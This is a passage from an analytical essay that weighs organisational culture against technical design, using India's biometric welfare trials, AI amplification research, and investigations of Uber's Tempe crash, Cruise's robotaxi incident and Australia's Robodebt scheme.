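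Deng and colleagues describe a shift at some AI companies from voluntary guidelines to mandatory checklists and internal audits. They report that leading companies require AI tools to meet particular risk thresholds before deployment. Some have also set up oversight boards with members from several departments. Engineers at these companies may have to follow a principle whether or not they agree with it.

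However, companies can make a process mandatory without following it, just as they can state values without acting on them. Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. An outsider who saw the requirement might think the company had solved the problem.

Stated values seem most likely to affect behaviour when people can tell what would breach them. The drug distributor McKesson lists integrity, customer-first, excellence, respect and accountability. Sull and colleagues observe that these could equally be the values of an airline or a bank. The biotechnology company Biogen explains its value of "pioneering" through specific behaviour, such as being open about what one doesn't know. An AI company could be more precise still by forbidding error rates for women more than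 a fifth higher than those for men. Developers could then check a model against that limit instead of arguing indefinitely about whether it is fair.

Someone also needs the time and authority to do the checking, and a breach needs a consequence, such as a delayed launch. Managers have to accept that consequence even when it costs money, or employees will learn to ignore the rule. These conditions are plausible inferences from the evidence, but none of these studies varied them one at a time. A company could test them by randomly assigning teams either a written principle or the same principle with a release limit and an independent reviewer, then comparing how many faults reached users.

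If the second group did better, stated values would explain only part of the difference. The release limit and the reviewer are changes to structure and incentives, and they might work just as well if nobody had written down the principle behind them.

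## Does the same technology turn out differently under different organisations?

Two Indian state governments came close to testing what happens when different organisations run similar technology. Between 2010 and 2017, both began checking welfare recipients' fingerprints, and the same economists worked with each government to introduce the checks in random order. Recipients in Andhra Pradesh got more money and got it sooner, while many people in Jharkhand lost food.

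### Aadhaar at the ration shop

Jharkhand used Aadhaar, the national identity system that Seth criticises. India has issued about 1.3 billion Aadhaar numbers since 2010, each linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. One of the main uses of Aadhaar is in the Public Distribution System, which provides about 800 million people with subsidised food through local ration shops. A customer puts a finger on a machine, which checks the fingerprint, usually over the internet, and the dealer then hands over the grain.

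Seth thinks this gave dealers more power over their customers. A dealer can blame the machine when he refuses someone, or treat grain the customer is entitled to as a favour. The customer has no easy way to appeal. Poorer people often need a social worker or an official to correct mistakes in their records, but the designers made no formal provision for this, so it happens informally and creates security risks. Seth takes the lack of deeper changes as a reason to doubt the Aadhaar team's commitment to equality.

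Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* supports part of this criticism. According to the article, the authority that runs Aadhaar responded to reports of exclusion with "blanket denial" and no data. The authority also said that it only provided a platform and that ministries were responsible for how they used it. Many of the AI practitioners whom Widder and Nafus interviewed took much the same view of their own components.

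However, reports of exclusion don't show how much of it the technology caused, because people also went without rations for other reasons. According to a 2019 national survey, Aadhaar problems had excluded 1.5% of people from rations and other problems had excluded 3.2% (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*). To measure the technology's effect, one needs to know what would have happened without it.

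Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish identity fraud, where someone claims a ration in another person's name, from quantity fraud, where the dealer gives the right person too little. A fingerprint check can prevent identity fraud, but it does little to stop a dealer who takes a customer's fingerprint and then hands over four kilos instead of five.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh issued its own biometric cards, called Smartcards, which worked offline. It used them to pay pensions and the wages from a national scheme that guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Under the old system, post offices handled the payments, and corrupt officials could report work that nobody had done and keep the money. When it introduced the cards, the state also hired agents in each village, who checked recipients' fingerprints and paid them on the spot.

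The government let the researchers randomise the order of the rollout across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people, according to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* (2017). The areas that came last, about two years after the first, served as the control group. The researchers also conducted almost 16,000 household interviews and compared the answers with official payment records, which showed how much the government paid out but not how much people received.

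The gap between the two is called leakage. The trial, published in 2016, found improvements in almost everything the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Effect of the Smartcard programme |
|---|---|
| Delay between work and payment | 29% shorter |
| Unpredictability of the delay | 39% lower |
| Time spent collecting wages | 19% less |
| Weekly earnings from the work scheme | 24% higher |
| Leakage of wages | Down 12.7 points from 30.8% |
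| Leakage of pensions | Down 2.9 points from 6% |

These gains did not come from excluding people. The researchers found no fall in access to either programme, and slightly more people may have taken part. About 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners who had experienced the new system preferred it. For the work scheme, the time recipients saved was worth about 260 million rupees, slightly more than the 240 million the system cost.

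The fingerprint checks were only partly responsible. Payments became faster and more predictable even for people without a Smartcard, once enough of their neighbours had enrolled for the village to switch to a local agent. Leakage fell only for people who had cards. This suggests that the agents improved the service and the biometrics reduced theft. The breakdown is less reliable than the overall results because the researchers did not randomly choose who enrolled.

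Andhra Pradesh's leaders nearly scrapped the programme anyway. Muralidharan and colleagues say that lower-level officials, who could no longer steal as easily, kept pointing to malfunctions and to recipients who had been inconvenienced. The leaders couldn't tell whether most recipients were worse off. Seth treats failure to act on reports from the field as a sign that a team lacks the right values, but acting quickly on these complaints could have ended a programme that helped millions of people.

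### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Jharkhand began requiring Aadhaar checks in its ration shops in 2016. Researchers randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts introduced the checks, using a sample that represented 15.1 million people. They conducted more than 14,000 household surveys to find out what people received.

In the first phase, dealers had to check each customer's fingerprint, but the government kept sending dealers the full amount of grain. Average leakage stayed at about 20%, and people in areas with the checks received about as much grain on average as people elsewhere. But the chance of receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, and customers made more wasted trips to the shop.

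Some beneficiaries also lost more than the average shows. About 23% had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar when the rollout began, and the value of what they received fell by about 10%. Spread across all beneficiaries, that loss lowers the average by only 2.3%, which even a large trial can easily miss. An official who looked only at the average might have concluded that the checks were harmless.

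The second phase, called reconciliation, began in July 2017. The state used the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left, and reduced the next shipment by that amount. If a dealer received 100 kilos and recorded handing out 70, he would get only 70 the next month, because he should still have 30.

This is sensible if the dealer really has the grain. But the state counted back over as many as 11 months of records. A dealer who received 100 kilos a month and recorded sales of 90 would appear to have a full month's supply after ten months, so the state would send him nothing. If he had already sold that grain illegally, or it had spoiled, his customers might go hungry.

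Something similar happened on a large scale. In the first month of reconciliation, the value of the rice and wheat the government sent fell by 31%, and the chance that a household received neither rose by 10 percentage points. Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after about four months. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

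Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to Aadhaar. The state later listed the removal of these "fake" cards among its achievements, counting each one as a saving whether or not anyone had depended on it. Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, economists who have studied Jharkhand's ration shops, point out in Ideas for India that most of the cards belonged to real households. Among those affected, they include the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died after prolonged hunger in September 2017.

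### Why the results differed

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service for recipients, so it let them keep the money that officials could no longer steal. Jharkhand, at the urging of the national government, wanted to save money. The two programmes differed in many other ways too:

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
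|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Mainly grain |
| Identity check | Smartcards, offline | Aadhaar, mostly online |
| Other changes | Payment agents in villages | Smaller grain shipments in the second phase |
| Rollout | Over several years, after pilots elsewhere | More than 90% complete within six months |
| Compulsory | No | Yes |
| If the check failed | Fingerprints on paper, or a local official's confirmation | A code sent by text message |
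| Governance rank among 19 states | 3rd | 17th |

The economists think the states' different paces and fallbacks resulted from their priorities. Andhra Pradesh had time to find problems and adjust its procedures. It never required a Smartcard for payment, and it readily overrode failed checks. Jharkhand made the checks compulsory when almost a quarter of beneficiaries had not yet linked their cards. Its official fallback was a code sent by text message, which people without a phone couldn't use, so there was often no working fallback in the shop.

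Officials in Jharkhand also regularly heard from activists that people were losing their rations, but many thought the activists were exaggerating a few cases because they opposed Aadhaar on ideological grounds. This is probably the best evidence in the comparison that shared assumptions affected the outcome, since the officials had the information and discounted it. However, it comes from the researchers' dealings with officials, not from a systematic study of what they believed.

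### The dispute over Jharkhand

Drèze and colleagues agree that people in Jharkhand suffered. They had already described the first phase as "pain without gain", based on their own smaller survey. They dispute that the second phase reduced corruption, and they think Aadhaar itself was a poor choice for rural ration shops.

In their view, reconciliation mostly recovered grain that had gone missing earlier. For months, dealers had been putting grain aside or selling it. When the state cut their shipments, some made up part of the shortfall from old stock, so customers lost less than the government saved. This appears in the data as a fall in leakage, but dealers can use up their old stock only once. By the fourth month, leakage was higher than expected from the earlier trend.

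Muralidharan and his co-authors replied that only reconciliation explains why shipments and leakage both fell so suddenly in July. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar drop. The effect was also larger in areas that had used the machines for longer, as one would expect if the accumulated records caused it. Even before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas expected the future bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, which suggests they expected fewer chances to steal.

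These are good reasons to believe that reconciliation caused the fall in leakage, but weaker evidence that the fall would have lasted. The dealers' expectations also proved premature, because the state dropped the policy within months.

The first month's figures fit Drèze's explanation better. Of every 100 rupees' worth of grain the state had been sending, customers received about 80. In July the state sent about 69. According to Muralidharan and his co-authors, about a third of the cut fell on customers, which would leave them with about 70. Taken literally, these rounded figures mean that leakage disappeared in one month. It is much more plausible that some dealers were handing out old stock than that nearly all had stopped stealing.

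The two sides also disagree about which figures to emphasise. Customers bore about a third of the cut in the first month, but 49% over the full four months. Muralidharan and his co-authors prefer the first-month figure because the state followed its own rules most closely then. That is reasonable for studying the rules, but dealers were also likely to have the most old stock left that month.

Drèze and colleagues also complained that popular summaries of the research gave the impression that a randomised experiment had shown a fall in leakage. Only the first phase was randomised in the usual sense, because reconciliation began everywhere at once. Muralidharan and his co-authors denied intending to mislead but accepted that they should have made this distinction. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) then said that the type of evidence had never been their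 main concern. They wanted convincing evidence, experimental or not, that leakage had fallen for good.

One disputed estimate is directly relevant to whether the design or the organisation was to blame. Muralidharan and his co-authors estimate that if the state had assumed every dealer began with no spare grain, reconciliation would still have reduced leakage, though by less, and would not have significantly harmed customers on average. The estimate relies on the random rollout, which left some areas with 11 months of records and others with only two. Drèze and colleagues call it very speculative. No area started with zero months of records, although two months is fairly close.

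If the estimate is right, a single accounting rule caused most of the harm in the second phase. The same officials, with the same desire to save money, could have avoided that harm by setting one number to zero. They chose instead to claim back months of missing grain from dealers who probably didn't have it, perhaps to save money or perhaps because they didn't realise the grain had gone.

Drèze and colleagues also suggest that smartcards would be simpler and more reliable than Aadhaar. Muralidharan and his co-authors answer that the checks did no more damage in places with poor internet connections, or in shops that had to work online, which is evidence that connectivity wasn't to blame. But the offline shops in Jharkhand still used Aadhaar, so the comparison can't show how Smartcards would have worked there.

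### How much of the difference was culture?

The comparison between the states is much weaker evidence than either trial. Within each state, a lottery decided which areas went first, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the programme. The states' priorities were not assigned at random, and the sample for judging the effect of organisations is only two states, however many households the researchers interviewed.

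State capacity is an obvious alternative explanation. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that it was decisive, because Jharkhand installed its machines faster than Andhra Pradesh introduced its cards. I find this only partly convincing, because installing thousands of machines is a different task from noticing that a widow's fingerprints no longer scan and sending someone with the authority to help her. The economists themselves warned in their 2017 summary for VoxDev that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other states, had put a lot of political effort into the Smartcards, and might be hard to imitate.

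Nor did anyone measure culture, and the economists have no survey of how officials in either state thought about their work. Political priorities are closer to what Seth calls a project's objectives, and Jharkhand's came largely from the national government. An official there might have cared a great deal about hungry families and still had orders to finish within six months. The economists do avoid some of the circularity in Seth's account of Facebook, because Andhra Pradesh explicitly set out to improve the service, so that aim was not just attributed to it in hindsight.

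The manual override shows how hard it is to divide the credit. Someone has to design the system to accept a transaction without a matching fingerprint. Someone else has to decide who may approve one, and the approver has to be available and willing. An analyst could call the override a technical feature, a decision right or a sign of concern for recipients, and each description would be partly correct.

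Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh where ration shops also used Aadhaar, is a closer match for Jharkhand. Researchers at the Center for Global Development surveyed 556 welfare beneficiaries there in 2018 and 2019. About 2% said that a technical failure had prevented them from getting their rations, close to the 2.4-percentage-point rise in people who received nothing in Jharkhand's first phase. But the problems in Krishna were reportedly short-lived, because village officials could approve a transaction when the machine failed. The state had also chosen not to look for bogus beneficiaries while it introduced the system.

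In Krishna, 70% of ration customers thought the new system was better and 28% thought it was worse. In the Jharkhand villages with online machines that Drèze and others surveyed in 2017, 64% of households that used the shops wanted to get rid of the machines. Krishna is the richest district in Andhra Pradesh, and its survey had no control group, so one shouldn't read too much into the gap. But both surveys covered the same identity system and the same kind of benefit, which the two famous trials did not. The comparison suggests that Aadhaar can fail about as often in two places but do more lasting harm where nobody nearby can correct the failure.

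The Indian evidence therefore supports the claim that the organisation contributes to the outcome, but it can't show that the organisation matters more than the design. It gives some support to the idea that an organisation's aims come first and shape the design, since the overrides and the slow rollout fit Andhra Pradesh's stated purpose. But those aims came from politicians, and a new government could change them without changing what most officials take for granted.

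### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who studies technology and international development, has a general theory that would explain results like these. In Communications of the ACM he describes technology as "an amplifier of human intent and capacity, and only an amplifier". It can do a great deal of good when the people using it are capable and well-meaning, but it often achieves nothing or does harm when they lack good intentions or the ability to use it properly.

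According to Toyama (2011), the same technology can turn out differently because people differ in their access to it, their capacity to use it, and what they are motivated to use it for. The first two differences explain why a new technology can widen inequality even if everyone wants the same thing from it. In Jharkhand, for example, households that had not linked their cards tended to be poorer and less educated, so a requirement that was trivial for some families made others lose their food.

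An amplifier enlarges an organisation's existing effects, good or bad, whereas some tools add the same benefit everywhere. Suppose one organisation leaves its users 10 points better off and another leaves them 10 points worse off. A tool that adds 5 points everywhere would bring them to +15 and −5, while an amplifier that increases existing effects by 50% would bring them to +15 and −15. Both tools produce the same result in the good organisation, so a successful pilot there can't show which kind of tool it is without a trial in a badly run organisation too.

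Toyama's theory fits the broad pattern in India. Fingerprint records helped Andhra Pradesh pay people properly and helped Jharkhand cut spending. The theory also explains why the checks achieved so little in Jharkhand's first phase, when the government did nothing with the information they produced.

The word "only" is harder to defend. Many local officials in Andhra Pradesh wanted to keep stealing, and the Smartcards made this harder. Toyama could fairly reply that the cards amplified the intentions of the state's leaders, who wanted the theft to stop. But the theory then needs a rule for deciding in advance whose intentions count, because one can always find somebody who wanted whatever happened. The leaders had presumably disliked theft before the Smartcards arrived, and the cards gave them a means of preventing it that they had lacked.

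Researchers who study software teams have recently used the same metaphor for AI. DORA, a Google research programme, has surveyed technology professionals for more than a decade. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, and concluded that AI mainly acts as an amplifier, making strong organisations stronger and the problems of struggling ones worse. InfoQ's *AI Is Amplifying Software Engineering Performance, Says the 2025 DORA Report* (2026) adds that AI did not automatically improve how well teams deliver software.

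This is plausible. Good automated tests catch many of an AI tool's mistakes, so a team that has them can let the tool write code quickly, while a team without them may just release more mistakes. But a survey at one point in time can't easily show that AI made the weak teams worse, because they already had problems. It would be more convincing to measure the same teams before and after they adopted AI, or to give the tools to a random selection of teams first, as Andhra Pradesh did with its cards. That is now difficult because AI use is almost universal among developers, according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025).

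Even if DORA is right, the strengths that AI amplifies are not all cultural. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the greatest returns to the quality of a company's internal platforms, the clarity of its workflows and the alignment of its teams. Platform quality is largely technical, and workflow clarity is mostly structural. Google sells platforms, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising their importance, but it has just as much interest in claiming that AI tools work well on their own.

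A team's skill at delivering software may also help it deliver something harmful. Jharkhand got its new system running in more than 90% of its ration shops within six months, which most project managers would consider excellent.

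## What do investigations of failed automation blame?

Unlike the economists who compared the two Indian states, accident investigators often have a systematic record of what people believed, because they can collect emails, video and testimony about how people behaved before anything went wrong. Many investigators look for causes in an organisation's safety culture, the part of its culture that governs how it treats hazards, warnings and mistakes.

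The best-known account of how a safety culture can decay is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in these joints after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttles had come back safely, so NASA and its contractor judged the damage an acceptable risk. Each judgement made the next one easier, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She argued that most of the managers had followed the rules and believed the launch was safe, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with astronauts' lives.

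Three well-documented failures of automation help show how much explanations like this can account for. The question in each case is whether a different technical design would have prevented the harm even if the organisation had stayed the same.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

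The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
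| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous movements, but discarded those movements whenever the type changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new, stationary object. Even if the software had recognised her as a pedestrian, it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

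The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but nothing alerted her when the delay began. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not if it could only reduce the severity. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

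The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's software disabled whenever it controlled the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

The NTSB's job is to find probable causes and recommend improvements, not to assign blame. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The board also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It called these three problems "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there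 while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

There was plenty of evidence that Uber's self-driving division managed safety badly. It had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations was responsible for safety despite having no experience in managing it. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

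Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Using a phone while operating a car was a sacking offence under its rules, but Uber dismissed only nine of them and gave the other nine more training. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

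This resembles what Vaughan described. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each uneventful trip made it easier to believe that nobody needed to watch the road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent in the same way, and wrote in a separate statement that they had removed the second person because everything was going so well.

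A different design would probably have prevented the death without any change in culture. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo had also designed the system to detect pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was doing about 44. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tried the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Uber's simulation suggested that its software from September 2018 would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

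An attentive operator would probably also have been enough to prevent the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

The organisation still helps to explain why the design was unsafe. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. When it returned to public roads nine months later, both systems were running. The two systems did conflict, but Uber could solve the problem once it had a strong enough reason. Uber had also used motorised dummies to train operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it, but it later halved the number of operators.

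### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for an instant, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise asked the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together, with parts of the engineering report blacked out. The reports describe two separate failures.

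Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that helped the car locate a collision detected only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but because it had recorded a side impact, it tried to pull over to the outermost lane and dragged her.

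The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its digital map hid this, so it set off again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one back wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

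No organisational finding explains the dragging, because nobody looked for one. Exponent's work excluded Cruise's safety culture, and Quinn Emanuel's excluded its safety processes. Either firm might otherwise have investigated how the map error went uncorrected, or whether anyone had tested what the car would do with a person underneath it.

A different design would very likely have prevented the dragging. The car could have stayed where it was after any collision with a person, or the map could have labelled the lane correctly. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over so that they would not sit in moving traffic, but blocking traffic would have been a minor problem after a collision like this one.

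The second failure began the next morning. At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues on Slack that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials, and it appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". Cruise then met the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. At each meeting, staff planned to play a 45-second video showing the dragging and wait for questions.

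Poor internet connections probably stopped the officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Later that day, city transport, police and fire officials watched the video without interruptions and asked about the dragging. In a narrow sense, then, this failure had a technical remedy too. With a better connection, the regulators might have learned what they needed to know, although it would have been more reliable for someone from Cruise to tell them.

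Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement, lack of coordination and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. Hours after they had the full recording, they were still showing journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

Some other problems were structural. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room", but nobody was clearly in charge of telling regulators the facts. A paralegal was mainly responsible for the company's written reports to NHTSA, and the first two left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October.

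The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise later agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

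The charge concerned a written record, so it doesn't prove that staff meant to deceive anyone in the meetings. But it shows a risk in explaining misconduct by culture. "Lack of coordination" describes employees who each assumed that someone else had told the regulator well enough, but it greatly understates the fault of people who knowingly file a false report.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Canberra Daily reports that the scheme collected more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019. Much of this money was never owed.

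The scheme relied on income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that an unemployed person can receive $500 a fortnight. She can earn $150 without losing any of it, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. She works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other half she has no work and correctly claims the full $500. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight:

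| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work | Any fortnight after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit | $0 | $500 | $75 |

The system would calculate that she was entitled to only $75 in each fortnight when she received $500, and that she therefore owed $425 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,525, although she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but not for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year.

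Officials then made the error worse. Extracts that Self-Employed Australia published from the Royal Commission's report describe an assumption in internal legal advice that anyone with a debt from averaging must have failed to report a change in income. This assumption could justify adding a penalty, so the woman in the example could have been penalised even though she had reported everything correctly.

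The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that the scheme's method was inaccurate and unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

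Lawyers had warned about the scheme before it began. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, a Department of Human Services document set out the scheme's main features in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services learned of the plan that October and sought legal advice. In November, lawyers advised it that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to the Department of Human Services at the time.

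The government had further chances to stop the scheme. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the resulting report left out concerns about whether averaging was lawful. The commission found that this had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reports. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017 the Department of Social Services' legal team sought advice to justify averaging when others were already questioning its lawfulness. A tribunal had also rejected the method in many individual cases. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

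The 2014 and 2017 episodes need different explanations. In 2014 one department had the advice and another was developing the scheme, so organisational structure could explain the failure. By 2017 the department's lawyers knew that the scheme's lawfulness was in doubt, and they looked for arguments in its favour. Better communication would not have helped then, because they didn't want to know whether the scheme was lawful.

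Holmes thought the motive was largely political. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described a rushed scheme, little interest in whether it was legal, and public servants who would go to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

Some Australian officials seem to have known that the scheme had a legal problem and concealed it. This differs from the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described, in which managers gradually came to believe that a dangerous practice was safe. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later examined the conduct of six people. According to Canberra Daily, it found that a deputy secretary had acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman, but it did not refer the findings to prosecutors. It cleared the former minister Scott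 Morrison of corruption and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice he received was misleading.

The system could have avoided the false debts by using tax data only to choose which cases to check, then calculating what each person owed from their payslips. But the software had not malfunctioned, since the department had asked for averaging. Checking payslips takes staff time, and accurate sums would have produced fewer debts, so the safer design would have undermined the savings ministers wanted. Making Robodebt lawful would therefore have meant giving up much of its purpose, whereas Uber could make its test cars safer and still test them.

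### Why an investigation can mislead

All three organisations look bad in these accounts, partly because readers know what happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more predictable than the others did. The same effect can distort an accident report. Landsberg wrote that the sequence of events in Tempe was predictable except for the exact time and place. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a manager looking at this record in early March 2018 might reasonably have felt reassured.

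Accident investigations also leave out organisations that had no accident. Suppose 50 companies are testing driverless cars, and 30 of them have a poor safety culture. Each year, a company with a poor culture has a 2% chance of a fatal crash and one with a good culture has a 1% chance. Over many years, about 75% of the fatal crashes will involve companies with a poor culture. If culture made no difference, the figure would still be 60%, because 60% of the companies have a poor culture.

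A few investigations can't distinguish between these possibilities. Three crashes would all involve a poor culture about 42% of the time if a poor culture doubled the risk, and about 22% of the time if it had no effect, so three such findings would be modest evidence that culture matters. Even if it does, 98% of the companies with a poor culture will have no fatal crash in a given year, and nobody will investigate them.

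The NTSB's report gives some indication of how common Uber's weaknesses may have been. Since 2017, federal guidance had encouraged developers of automated cars to publish a voluntary assessment of their approach to safety. By November 2019, only 16 had done so, while 62 had permission to test in California alone, so at least 46 of those 62 had not. Like most of these developers, Uber had not submitted an assessment before its crash. A missing document is a crude sign of culture, but investigators would need comparisons like this to know which of a company's faults were unusual.

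The word "culture" can also become a label for whatever went wrong. The NTSB wrote that Uber's inadequate culture was "exhibited by" a lack of risk assessment and oversight, and also that the culture had caused inadequate risk assessment and oversight. This is the same circular reasoning that weakened Seth's account of Facebook. Most items on the board's list, such as the lack of a safety manager, are matters of structure, and some researchers think structure produces culture.

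One piece of the NTSB's evidence avoids this circular reasoning. Uber had a policy of testing operators for drugs but applied it only sporadically, and did not test the operator even after the crash. The board ruled out impairment as a cause, so the neglected policy is a sign of how Uber treated its safety rules, regardless of what caused the death.

Using one word for all three cases also hides how little they have in common. Uber lacked safety staff and supervision, Cruise's leaders saw regulators as opponents, and the Australian officials behind Robodebt wanted to please ministers. A safety department might have helped Uber a great deal, but a similar check might not have helped with Robodebt, because the officials already had lawyers whose job was to tell them what the law allowed.

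Investigators' findings also depend on their instructions. Exponent was asked to explain the car's movements and found a misjudged impact and a bad map, while Quinn Emanuel, which was asked to explain the company's conduct, found poor leadership. If Cruise had asked only for Exponent's report, the accident would look like a purely technical failure.

### Warnings from before the accident

Investigators accused of hindsight have a good answer, because documents from before the harm show people raising the problem. Knowledge of what came later can't have affected what those documents say, although it can affect which ones investigators pick out of thousands.

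Robodebt has the strongest records. The advice of November 2014 came before the scheme and addressed the exact method that later failed. It would have been correct even if the scheme had harmed no one, and anyone could have checked it against the legislation at the time. Hindsight therefore does little to explain why the advice now looks important.

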